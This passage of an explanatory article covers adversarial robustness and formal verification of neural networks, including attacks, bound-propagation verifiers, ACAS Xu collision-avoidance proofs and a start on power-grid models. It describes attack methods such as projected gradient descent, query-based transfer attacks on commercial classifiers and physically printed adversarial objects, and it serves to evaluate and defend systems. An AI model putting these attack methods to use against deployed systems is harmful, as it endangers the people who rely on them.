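# Adversarial robustness analysis in real-world systems beyond image classification

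## What does robustness analysis compute, and what changes when the input is not a picture?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Its input is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, sensor readings or samples of a sound wave, and its output is another list. The network computes the output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Robustness analysis is the study of how much limited changes to the input can change the output. An analyst can search for the most damaging change, or try to prove that no harmful one exists. Accuracy on a set of test inputs does not show whether a harmful change exists, because it is measured only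 on those inputs and not on the ones close to them.

Early work on adversarial robustness focused on photographs and handwritten digits. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that barely perceptible changes could make image classifiers fail, and named the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of networks and introduced a one-step attack that exploits it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulated attack and defence as a single optimisation problem, and its multi-step attack became a standard tool.

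### The property

Let f be the network and x the input of interest. The perturbation set S(x) contains every changed input that the analysis allows, for example every sensor reading within 5% of its measured value. Let A be the set of acceptable outputs. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ in S(x), f(x′) lies in A.

The word "local" matters: the property covers the surroundings of one input and implies nothing about an input far away.

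A classifier produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it picks class c at x. The margin at x′ is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class, and A is the set of outputs with a positive margin. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with a perturbation set in which no pixel changes by more than a small number ε. In that paper, c is the class the network assigned to x, so a proof shows that the answer stays the same across the perturbation set, whether or not it is correct.

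When the output is a number, A is usually a range. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example in which a network steers a drone, and the steering angle must not exceed 20 for any intruder distance from 4 to 6 and any approach angle from 1 to 5. The paper also allows a different range for each input, such as 0 to 500 mph for an intruder's speed, whereas image work usually applies one ε to every pixel. The steering property also has a margin, which is 20 minus the output. For both kinds of property, the analysis therefore finds the smallest margin anywhere in S(x) and checks its sign.

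Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard, as *BaB-prob* (2025) notes, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. In practice, analysts use attacks to find an actual input, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and verification to compute an upper bound.

### Searching for the worst change

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the output gets worse, and the gradient of L with respect to the input, which shows how L changes when each input number moves a little. Software obtains this gradient with the same backward calculation that it uses in training. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues repeat the move with a smaller step α:

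x(k+1) = Π [ x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k))) ]

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step lands outside S(x), the attack moves to the nearest point inside, which for a box means clipping each number to its range. The attack starts from a random point in S(x) and repeats the step until the loss stops rising. It then restarts from another point and keeps the input with the highest loss found.

A small example shows the mechanics. Two sensors measure the same quantity, whose true value is 1, and each may be off by 10%, so x1 and x2 both lie in [0.9, 1.1]. A network with two ReLUs computes how far they disagree:

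f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Engineers require the output to stay at or below 0.3. The attack starts at (1.00, 1.02), where the output is 0.02. The output rises when x1 falls and x2 rises, so a step of 0.05 in each leads to (0.95, 1.07), where the output is 0.12. The next step reaches (0.90, 1.12), and clipping moves it back to (0.90, 1.10), where the output is 0.20. No further step raises the output, and 0.20 is the true maximum.

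An attack that starts at (1.00, 1.00) instead stays there and reports an output of 0, because both ReLUs receive exactly zero and common software assigns them a slope of zero at that input. Analysts restart attacks from random points partly to avoid this problem. When Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, so a failed attack is some evidence of robustness but not proof. They tested only digits and small photographs, and there is no particular reason to expect the same clustering in other systems, such as a model of a power grid.

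### Proving that no harmful change exists

Verification works on whole sets of inputs at once. Its simplest form is interval bound propagation. As *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes it, the verifier takes the lowest and highest value of each input and computes the lowest and highest value that the first layer could produce, then does the same for each later layer up to the output. In the sensor example, x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.2. The second ReLU has the same output range, so their sum lies between 0 and 0.4.

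That bound is sound, meaning that the output never exceeds it for any allowed input. But no allowed input reaches it, because the first ReLU outputs 0.2 only when x1 is far above x2, and the second only when x1 is far below x2. If the limit is 0.3, which lies between the true maximum and the bound, the verifier cannot determine whether the output stays within the limit. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent even though they share inputs, which Wang and colleagues call the dependency problem. In their steering example, plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22 on the angle, above the limit of 20. The two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. If the verifier keeps these as formulas and subtracts them, it gets x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so the property holds.

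Branch and bound reduces the slack by splitting the problem into cases. In the loop Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier first bounds the margin over the whole perturbation set and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks a ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so the bounds usually tighten. The verifier discards every subproblem it can prove, splits the others again, and reports the property as proved when none remain. If it finds an actual input that violates the property, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

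For the two sensors, the analysis can be split into two cases. When x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first outputs at most 0.2. When x1 < x2, the first outputs zero and the second outputs at most 0.2. These cases cover every allowed input, so the total output never exceeds 0.2 and the limit of 0.3 holds.

After the split fixes the sign of the first ReLU's input, the verifier has to use that sign when it bounds the second ReLU, and much of the engineering in modern verifiers concerns this step. Plain interval propagation cannot do it. It still places x2 − x1 between −0.2 and 0.2, so the total stays at 0.4, and splitting the second ReLU as well leaves a case where the total is still 0.4. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved the problem for a tighter family of bounds. It attaches a multiplier β to each split neuron, which penalizes inputs on the wrong side of the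 split. Any β of zero or more gives a sound bound, and a few gradient steps find values that make it tight. The verifier was up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones that used a linear-programming solver for each subproblem.

These tighter bounds are straight lines. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) is never below ReLU(z) on that range. For the sensors, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so the line is 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs cancels the terms in x1 − x2 and leaves an upper bound of 0.2, which proves the sensor property without any split. Linear bounds alone are rarely enough for deep networks, because each layer loosens the bounds further.

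A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the steering example, halving the range of the approach angle lowers the interval bound from 22 to exactly 20, which is just enough. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) rejects this approach for inputs with many dimensions and splits only ReLUs. An image has thousands of dimensions, but a controller may have only a handful of inputs, and halving their ranges can then be sensible.

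Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of signs, although the bounds remove many of them because a ReLU whose input provably keeps one sign needs no split. A complete verifier would always reach a yes or no given unlimited time, but it may time out in practice, and the annual verification competition sets a time limit for every problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that first place went to a tool that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, but the size of network such tools can handle is a separate constraint. A result of "unknown" means that the verifier reached no answer, and an analyst should not treat it as a weak pass or a weak fail.

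### Worst case, bad luck and bad intent

The sensor example also shows why testing with random noise is a poor substitute for robustness analysis. If the two errors are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the output exceeds 0.19 only about once in 400 readings, but an attacker who sets both readings can push it above 0.19 every time.

The gap between random and adversarial changes widens as the number of inputs grows. Take a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of typical size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by about εmn, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel and the typical shift is only about εm√n. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard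 (2016) proved a matching result for classifiers whose decision boundary is not too sharply curved. To alter the label, random noise has to be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change. That factor is 28 for a 784-pixel digit and a little over 2 for a controller with five inputs, though the estimate is rough at that size. They also considered an attacker confined to a random subset of directions. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which can still escape notice in a large image.

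Szegedy and colleagues had measured the same effect. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a small digit classifier misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Even at a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, classification was right about half the time.

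The size of an input change is separate from its cause. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) follows a German standard in separating adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as rain, blur and transmission errors. Engineering systems are subject to many kinds of unintended change. The examples in *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on wireless systems, include ageing components, clock drift, miscalibrated sensors and equipment installed in the wrong place.

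A proof over S(x) holds for every input in the set, whether it comes from an attacker or from natural causes. If an attacker can choose the input, one reachable counterexample may be enough for a break-in. If inputs vary only through natural causes, the engineer also needs to know how often a counterexample occurs, which worst-case analysis doesn't measure. Probabilistic verification, the subject of *BaB-prob*, fills part of this gap by checking whether the property holds with high probability under an assumed distribution of inputs, so the result's reliability depends on how well that distribution matches the real one.

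### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack, such as projected gradient descent in its basic form, uses full knowledge of the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on a different network and applies it unchanged to the target. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples built for one model fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. An attacker can improve the odds by querying the target, training a substitute network on its outputs and attacking the substitute. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 queries were enough to make a commercial classifier from Amazon misclassify 96% of the crafted inputs and one from Google misclassify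 89%.

Transfer attacks also expose gradient masking, a common condition in which a weak network looks robust because its gradients carry too little information to guide an attack. The stuck attack at (1.00, 1.00) is a small example. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a defence that made a network robust to small changes around its training inputs. Adversarial examples from a substitute network still fooled the defended network up to 71% of the time, although the same kind of defence held up when it was trained on changes twice as large.

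Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading conference. Seven depended on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper lists warning signs of gradient masking that are useful in any field: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds failures that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

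Deployed equipment can mask gradients by accident. Digitisers, thresholds and compression routines turn a smooth signal into steps, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the real component in the forward calculation and substitute a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. An evaluation that omits this may attribute to the network robustness that comes from a rounding operation, which an attacker can work around.

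### One change for many conditions

Whether somebody can produce a computed perturbation in the world, and whether it survives the path to the network, is the issue of physical realisability. A change to a printed pattern that works from one camera position may fail when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a remedy called expectation over transformation. Let t be one possible path from the object to the network (a viewpoint, a level of lighting, some camera noise) and T a probability distribution over such paths. The attacker then chooses x′ to maximise

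E over t from T of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards success averaged over the paths, and the second, with weight λ, keeps the result looking like the original. At each gradient step, the attacker draws a fresh batch of paths, computes the gradient through each, and averages the gradients.

The method's best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The attack did somewhat better in simulation, with an average success rate of 83% over 200 textured objects. No one can write down the true distribution of physical conditions, so the team used an approximation and tested the printed objects with a camera. They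 also found that an attack meant to work across a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change to the object. Because the method optimises an average over conditions, the attack can still fail in some of them, which may matter a good deal to an attacker who needs to succeed on the first attempt.

The formula applies beyond cameras to paths such as echoes in a room or distortions in a radio channel, provided that someone can model them well enough to compute gradients.

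### Away from pictures

The same definition and algorithms apply to other inputs, but S(x) and A have to be chosen again. Most of the difficulty in applied work is in choosing them.

Two pixels are on the same scale, so a single ε makes sense for both. A speed in metres per second and an angle in radians have no common ε until somebody decides how to scale them, and that decision affects which inputs look fragile. Physical laws also link inputs. If the two sensors share a power supply, for example, their errors might move together, so that the readings never differ by more than 0.05. The box [0.9, 1.1] × [0.9, 1.1] then contains many pairs that the hardware cannot produce. A proof over the box is still valid, because the box includes every real case. But if the limit were 0.1, a verifier would return (0.9, 1.1) as a counterexample, even though that pair could never occur. Leaving real inputs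 out of the set is worse, because the proof then doesn't cover them.

For images, ε is usually kept small so that a person will not notice the change. Mądry and colleagues, for example, choose their perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity. Nobody looks at a radio waveform or a table of grid voltages in that way, so "imperceptible" may have no meaning there. The limit has to come instead from the accuracy of the sensor, the strength of the attacker's transmitter (which radio engineers state in decibels), or what a malicious file must still be able to do. Goodfellow and colleagues argued, in work on images, that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the recording device. That argument also applies to other sensors, because they all have limited precision.

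The kind of output changes as well. A classifier's label either changes or doesn't, whereas a voltage estimate can be slightly or badly wrong, so an engineer has to decide in advance how much error is acceptable. The wireless tutorial sets two conditions. The cost of an error must stay below a threshold t over the whole set, and a small disturbance of size ε must shift the cost by no more than l·ε, so l measures sensitivity. For the two sensors, starting from equal readings, l is 2. When the output is an action such as "turn left", even the threshold is hard to state, because the same action can be right in one situation and fatal in another.

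Finally, the network is only one part of a system. Filters, digitisers and other software process the signal before it reaches the network, and a controller, a protection relay or a person acts on the output. Any of these may absorb an error or enlarge it. The survey of image recognition found that researchers mostly assess the robustness of the model, while the international standards define robustness for the whole AI system, as the degree to which it maintains its level of performance under any circumstances. Model-level and system-level robustness differ most in a closed loop, where the network's output changes the state of the system and therefore the network's next input. An error that is harmless once may repeat until it does harm, or the loop may correct it within a second. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, extends branch and bound to networks inside feedback systems. The verifier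 must carry its bounds from one time step to the next, so any looseness in the bounds at the first step enlarges the set of states from which the second begins.

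## Can a network that advises pilots be shown safe in every encounter?

Aircraft collision avoidance is a closed loop in which an onboard computer advises the pilot, the pilot turns or climbs, and the new positions of the aircraft determine the next advice. The computer is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision, works independently of air traffic control, and is most active in the final minute before a possible impact. Large airliners must carry a system of this kind, TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which equipping one of the two aircraft with TCAS cuts the risk of collision about eightfold. But TCAS's hand-written rules have become hard to change, and it gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table computed in advance. The ACAS Xa version tells pilots of large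 aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu adds turns for unmanned aircraft.

### From a table to a network

To build the table, designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. A reward function penalises collisions heavily and alerts lightly. The computer then gives every pair of state s and advisory a a score Q(s, a), and repeats this update until the scores settle:

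Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ discounts future rewards. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the next advisory a′. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

Every extra state variable multiplies the number of entries in the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes and a heavily thinned ACAS Xu table at more than 2 GB. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, so engineers trained small networks to reproduce the scores. Unusually for machine learning, the right answer is known for every entry, and the network can train on all of them.

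*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed the best-known set, an early prototype for ACAS Xu made up of 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the bearing θ to it, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six layers with a total of 300 ReLUs produce a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. These networks select the advisory with the lowest score.

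### Checking one answer at a time

A network can match the table at every tabulated point and still give strange advice in between. To look for such cases, Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, for which "clear of conflict" must not be the answer. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

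if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. The network must then repeat "weak left" or declare the conflict over:

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds lie between 600 and 1200,
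then the lowest score belongs to "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

Both properties cover a whole slice of the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is specified to work. Local robustness covers only inputs near one measured state, so neither property describes it, but the computation is the same as for local robustness.

The verifier in this case, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. A network's weighted sums are linear, but its ReLUs are not. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU relation temporarily, and repairs the violations one by one. The paper's worked example is a tiny network in which two ReLUs receive z and −z and the output is their sum, much like the two-sensor network with z in place of x1 − x2. The task is to determine whether some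 z between 0 and 1 produces an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. The output no longer equals the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so it sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still zero, so it raises the input to 0.5, which forces z to 0.5. The second ReLU now receives −0.5, so its output of zero is correct. All the constraints hold, and the solver returns z = 0.5.

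To test a safety property, the solver searches in this way for an input that violates it. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem on the sign of that ReLU's input, as branch and bound does. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists. (The arithmetic itself involves small rounding errors, which the team monitored but could not rule out as a source of wrong answers.)

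Proving property 3 for all 42 networks it covers took about eight hours of computing. Property 1, which caps the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, held for 41 networks. The solver ran out of time on the other four and on property 7, which covers almost the entire operating domain of one network. Property 8 was false. The counterexample was an input where the network disagreed with the table. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

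Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team decided that the networks were fine. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they sometimes broke the rule in encounters with no danger. A counterexample may therefore be due to a badly chosen property rather than a bad network, and someone who understands the aircraft has to decide which.

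Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five arbitrary input points of one network. At three of them, changing the input values by up to 0.1 each never altered the advisory. At the other two, the largest change that never altered it was between 0.025 and 0.05. These limits depend on how the inputs are scaled, so they are harder to interpret than the ten properties, which have a separate range for each input.

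These networks have since become a standard test for verification tools, and Ladner and colleagues still list them among the benchmarks of the 2026 competition.

### Following an encounter through time

Property 3 guarantees that the network issues some turn. A network that alternated between "left" and "right" every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft could still fly straight into the intruder. A proof that aircraft stay apart has to include how they move and what the network advises a second later.

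Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for two systems they built and published because parts of ACAS X were not public. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) has 40 networks that advise turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) has nine that advise climbs and descents. The HCAS networks gave the correct advisory in 97.9% of cases and the VCAS networks in 94.9%. These percentages don't show whether the remaining errors are dangerous. An error on the boundary between two acceptable advisories may be harmless, but a single error in the wrong situation might cause a collision.

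Their method divides the space of encounters into small cells. For each cell, ReluVal, the symbolic-interval verifier from the drone-steering example, computes every advisory the network could issue inside it. The method then works out where the aircraft could be one second later under each of those advisories, and marks every cell that this region touches as reachable. It repeats this step until the reachable cells include a near mid-air collision, meaning a separation below 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, or until the set of reachable cells stops changing. In the second case, further steps would add no new cells, so the aircraft never come that close.

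For VCAS with an intruder in level flight, the motion over one second is

h′ = h − v − a/2

where h is the intruder's height above the aircraft, v is the aircraft's vertical speed and a is its vertical acceleration. Suppose a cell covers h from 200 to 210 feet and v from 0 to 5 feet per second, and the network orders a descent with a = −12.2 feet per second squared. A second later, h lies between 201.1 and 216.1 feet. If the cells are 10 feet high, this range touches two of them, so the method continues with 200 to 220 feet. The extra few feet add up over many steps, so a failed proof is not evidence of a collision.

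VCAS passed with 653,600 cells and about five and a half hours of processor time. HCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours, and it passed too. The proofs depend on assumptions about people and aircraft, and Julian and Kochenderfer loosened these to see when the proofs would fail:

| Change in the assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| VCAS: the pilot's acceleration may be off by up to 5 ft/s² | Still safe, with 101 feet of separation when the aircraft meet horizontally |
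| VCAS: off by up to 6 ft/s² | No proof |
| VCAS: the pilot may respond up to 3 seconds late | No proof until a rule forbids repeated reversals |
| HCAS: turn rates vary slightly from their nominal values | No proof until the team changed the table and retrained the networks |
| HCAS: the intruder is as fast as the aircraft | No proof |
| HCAS: position errors of up to 5% of the range | No proof, because the advice can keep reversing |

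The most interesting case is a pilot who responds late. The intruder is slightly above, and the network advises the pilot to descend, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. After the aircraft climbs through the intruder's altitude, the network switches its advice to "climb", and the pilot now begins to descend. Each advisory is reasonable at the moment the network issues it.

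An intruder that is as fast as the aircraft and manoeuvres as well can chase it into a collision, so no advisory system can be proved safe at equal speeds if the intruder can move freely. HCAS was proved safe only for fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder.

Another approach is to analyse the aircraft's motion separately from the network. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the region in which each advisory is safe, then used Reluplex to look for cases where a network issues it elsewhere, and found thousands. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also starts from a proof about the aircraft's motion and checks the vertical networks against it, with no time limit on the guarantee. For intruders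 in level flight, the networks used after a "do not climb" or "do not descend" advisory were each proved safe in under half an hour. The search also found an unsafe case in which a network advised a strong descent just after a climb advisory. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the absolute guarantee with a probabilistic one, based on a random model of how the aircraft move. This makes it possible to allow for unlikely pilot behaviour without counting every unlikely collision as a failure.

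### The original networks collide

HCAS and VCAS are simplified systems. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead tried to prove the original 45 networks safe over their full range of speeds and angles. To make this as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

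Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions. They divided all such states into about 1.3 million small sets and computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the required advisory, and repeated the step until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate. To make the check finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. They then only had to run the network at each grid point, and didn't need to analyse its layers.

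The search usually found a collision within a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding showed that the original networks also allow collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

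Earlier developers had tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of that size under their own ideal conditions, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole range. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes, so most batches of the second kind had none. These figures are not accident rates, since evenly drawn encounters don't resemble real traffic, but they show how easily a large simulation can miss a failure that a systematic search finds in a minute. Simulation studies also usually score a system by how much it reduces total collisions, so a system can score well while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

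Bak and Tran proved that a version of the network that rounds its inputs is safe for aircraft flying between 1000 and 1200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original network, in which they found another collision at 964 feet per second.

### Storing the exceptions

With a safety net, developers don't have to prove that the network is right everywhere. They run the trained network on every entry of the table, find each entry where it gives the wrong advisory, and save the right one in a small separate store. In flight, the software issues the stored advisory if there is one for the current state, and otherwise uses the network's.

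Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for part of ACAS Xu. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, that version divided the encounters into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes with edges at the table's grid values. A fast bound-propagation tool was used to try to prove, for each box, that the network could issue only advisories consistent with the table. Reluplex and a similar solver were then used on the boxes it could not settle, and any box still without a proof went into the store. The two best designs were consistent with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of boxes. The study covered only encounters at one pair of speeds, with no vertical separation left between the aircraft.

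Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied the idea to all of HCAS and VCAS in 2026 to find which networks make the total smallest. They varied the activation function, the number of layers (two to seven), the width (25 to 200 neurons) and the training target, with five training runs for each combination. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Wider networks gave less consistent results and did not reduce the number of stored exceptions. ReLU worked better than two newer activation functions, and the team suggests this is because its sharp corners suit a table whose advice changes abruptly between regions. Training the network to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores helped most, cutting the typical number of stored exceptions at least tenfold for small networks.

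| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network gives the right advisory | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit on the 512 MB computer. An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that an ACAS X table takes 4 GiB, which is about 860 times the total for HCAS and 18 times the total for VCAS.

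That comparison overstates the savings, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than ACAS X. Julian and Kochenderfer put the full score tables for HCAS and VCAS at 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the savings against those tables are closer to eight and five times. Even those figures compare a table of all the scores with a system that returns only the winning advisory. A plain list of the winning advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the safety net. The team estimates that more compact storage could bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB. On systems this small, though, the study shows that a safety net works but gives little evidence that it is the best way to save memory.

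The case for using a network rests on the full ACAS X, where a simple list might be too large. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of ACAS Xu has around 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS. But we can't infer from HCAS how many mistakes a network would make on the larger table, and the team warns against using its figures to estimate size. Dropping the scores also creates a problem when several intruders are nearby, because ACAS X uses the scores to choose an advisory and a network trained only to identify the best-scoring advisory can't supply them.

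### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues say that their safety nets guarantee "100% correct outputs" across the discretised input space. This is true at the grid points, because the team checked every one and stored every mistake. But a real intruder is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the software rounds the measured state to the nearest one and gives the advice for that point. The HCAS grid has a bearing only every 9 degrees, so at a distance of 5000 feet the rounding can shift the intruder sideways by almost 400 feet, not much less than the 500 feet that define a near-collision. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring points instead, so a safety net can match every entry in the table and still give different advice from the system it replaces.

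The 2021 version is stronger in this respect because its proofs cover every point inside a box, including the states between the grid values. However, it needed a verifier call for each box and covered a much narrower range of encounters. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

Both versions define a correct answer as the one in the table, but the table can be wrong. Its designers chose the penalties for collisions and alerts and the probabilities of different manoeuvres, and they accepted some risk to limit nuisance alerts. When the safety proof for HCAS no longer held under slightly variable turn rates, Julian and Kochenderfer restored it by lowering the penalty for alerts and computing a new table. The retrained networks alerted more often and kept the aircraft further apart. Networks that copied the old table perfectly would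 have kept any weakness it had. Sensor errors are a separate problem, because a safety net returns the table's advice for the intruder's measured position, even if its true position is different.

Engineers need these results to decide whether the compressed system can fly and where to overrule the network. To fly, the system must fit on the computer, and its developers must be able to show regulators that it meets its specification. European guidance calls for verification against requirements, and a complete check of a finite table is unusually direct evidence of that. Stored exceptions overrule the network at roughly 7,500 grid points in HCAS and 810,000 in VCAS, and the rule against repeated reversals overrules it whenever a pilot's delay would cause another switch. With a safety net, the system gives the table's answer at every grid point even if the network is poor, but a less accurate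 network requires more memory.

Showing whether the aircraft then stay apart requires a closed-loop check of the combined system. Rounding weakens the guarantee between grid points, but it would make this check easier, because Bak and Tran's backward search requires only that the system can be run on a finite set of states.

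## How large can the worst error of a learned power-grid model be?

Each collision-avoidance network has only five inputs, so engineers can tabulate combinations of input values and check every entry. A neural network that helps run a power grid may have a thousand inputs, because it needs the demand at every place the grid supplies. Nobody can tabulate the combinations for that many inputs, and random tests rarely include the ones that cause the worst errors.

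Grid operators decide how much each power station generates by solving optimal power flow (OPF), the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost while keeping all equipment within its limits. Generators have minimum and maximum outputs, and lines overheat if they carry too much current. The voltage must also stay close to its nominal value at every bus, which is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. According to *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025), operators often solve OPF every 15 minutes, using iterative methods that struggle to keep up with changing wind and solar output. A neural network trained on solved examples can predict an answer in a single pass, but it only imitates answers that respected the limits, while a conventional solver enforces them.

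The full problem, called AC-OPF, covers voltages and both active and reactive power. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth in every cycle and affects the voltage. The equations are nonlinear because they multiply voltages together. DC-OPF is a common linear approximation that treats every voltage magnitude as constant.

### The worst case as a maximum

For a grid, the perturbation set is usually the whole range of possible demand, D. In a typical study, each load can be anywhere from 60% to 100% of its maximum. Let c(d) be a generator output, line flow or voltage that follows from the network's prediction for demand d, and let c_min and c_max be its limits. The worst-case violation is

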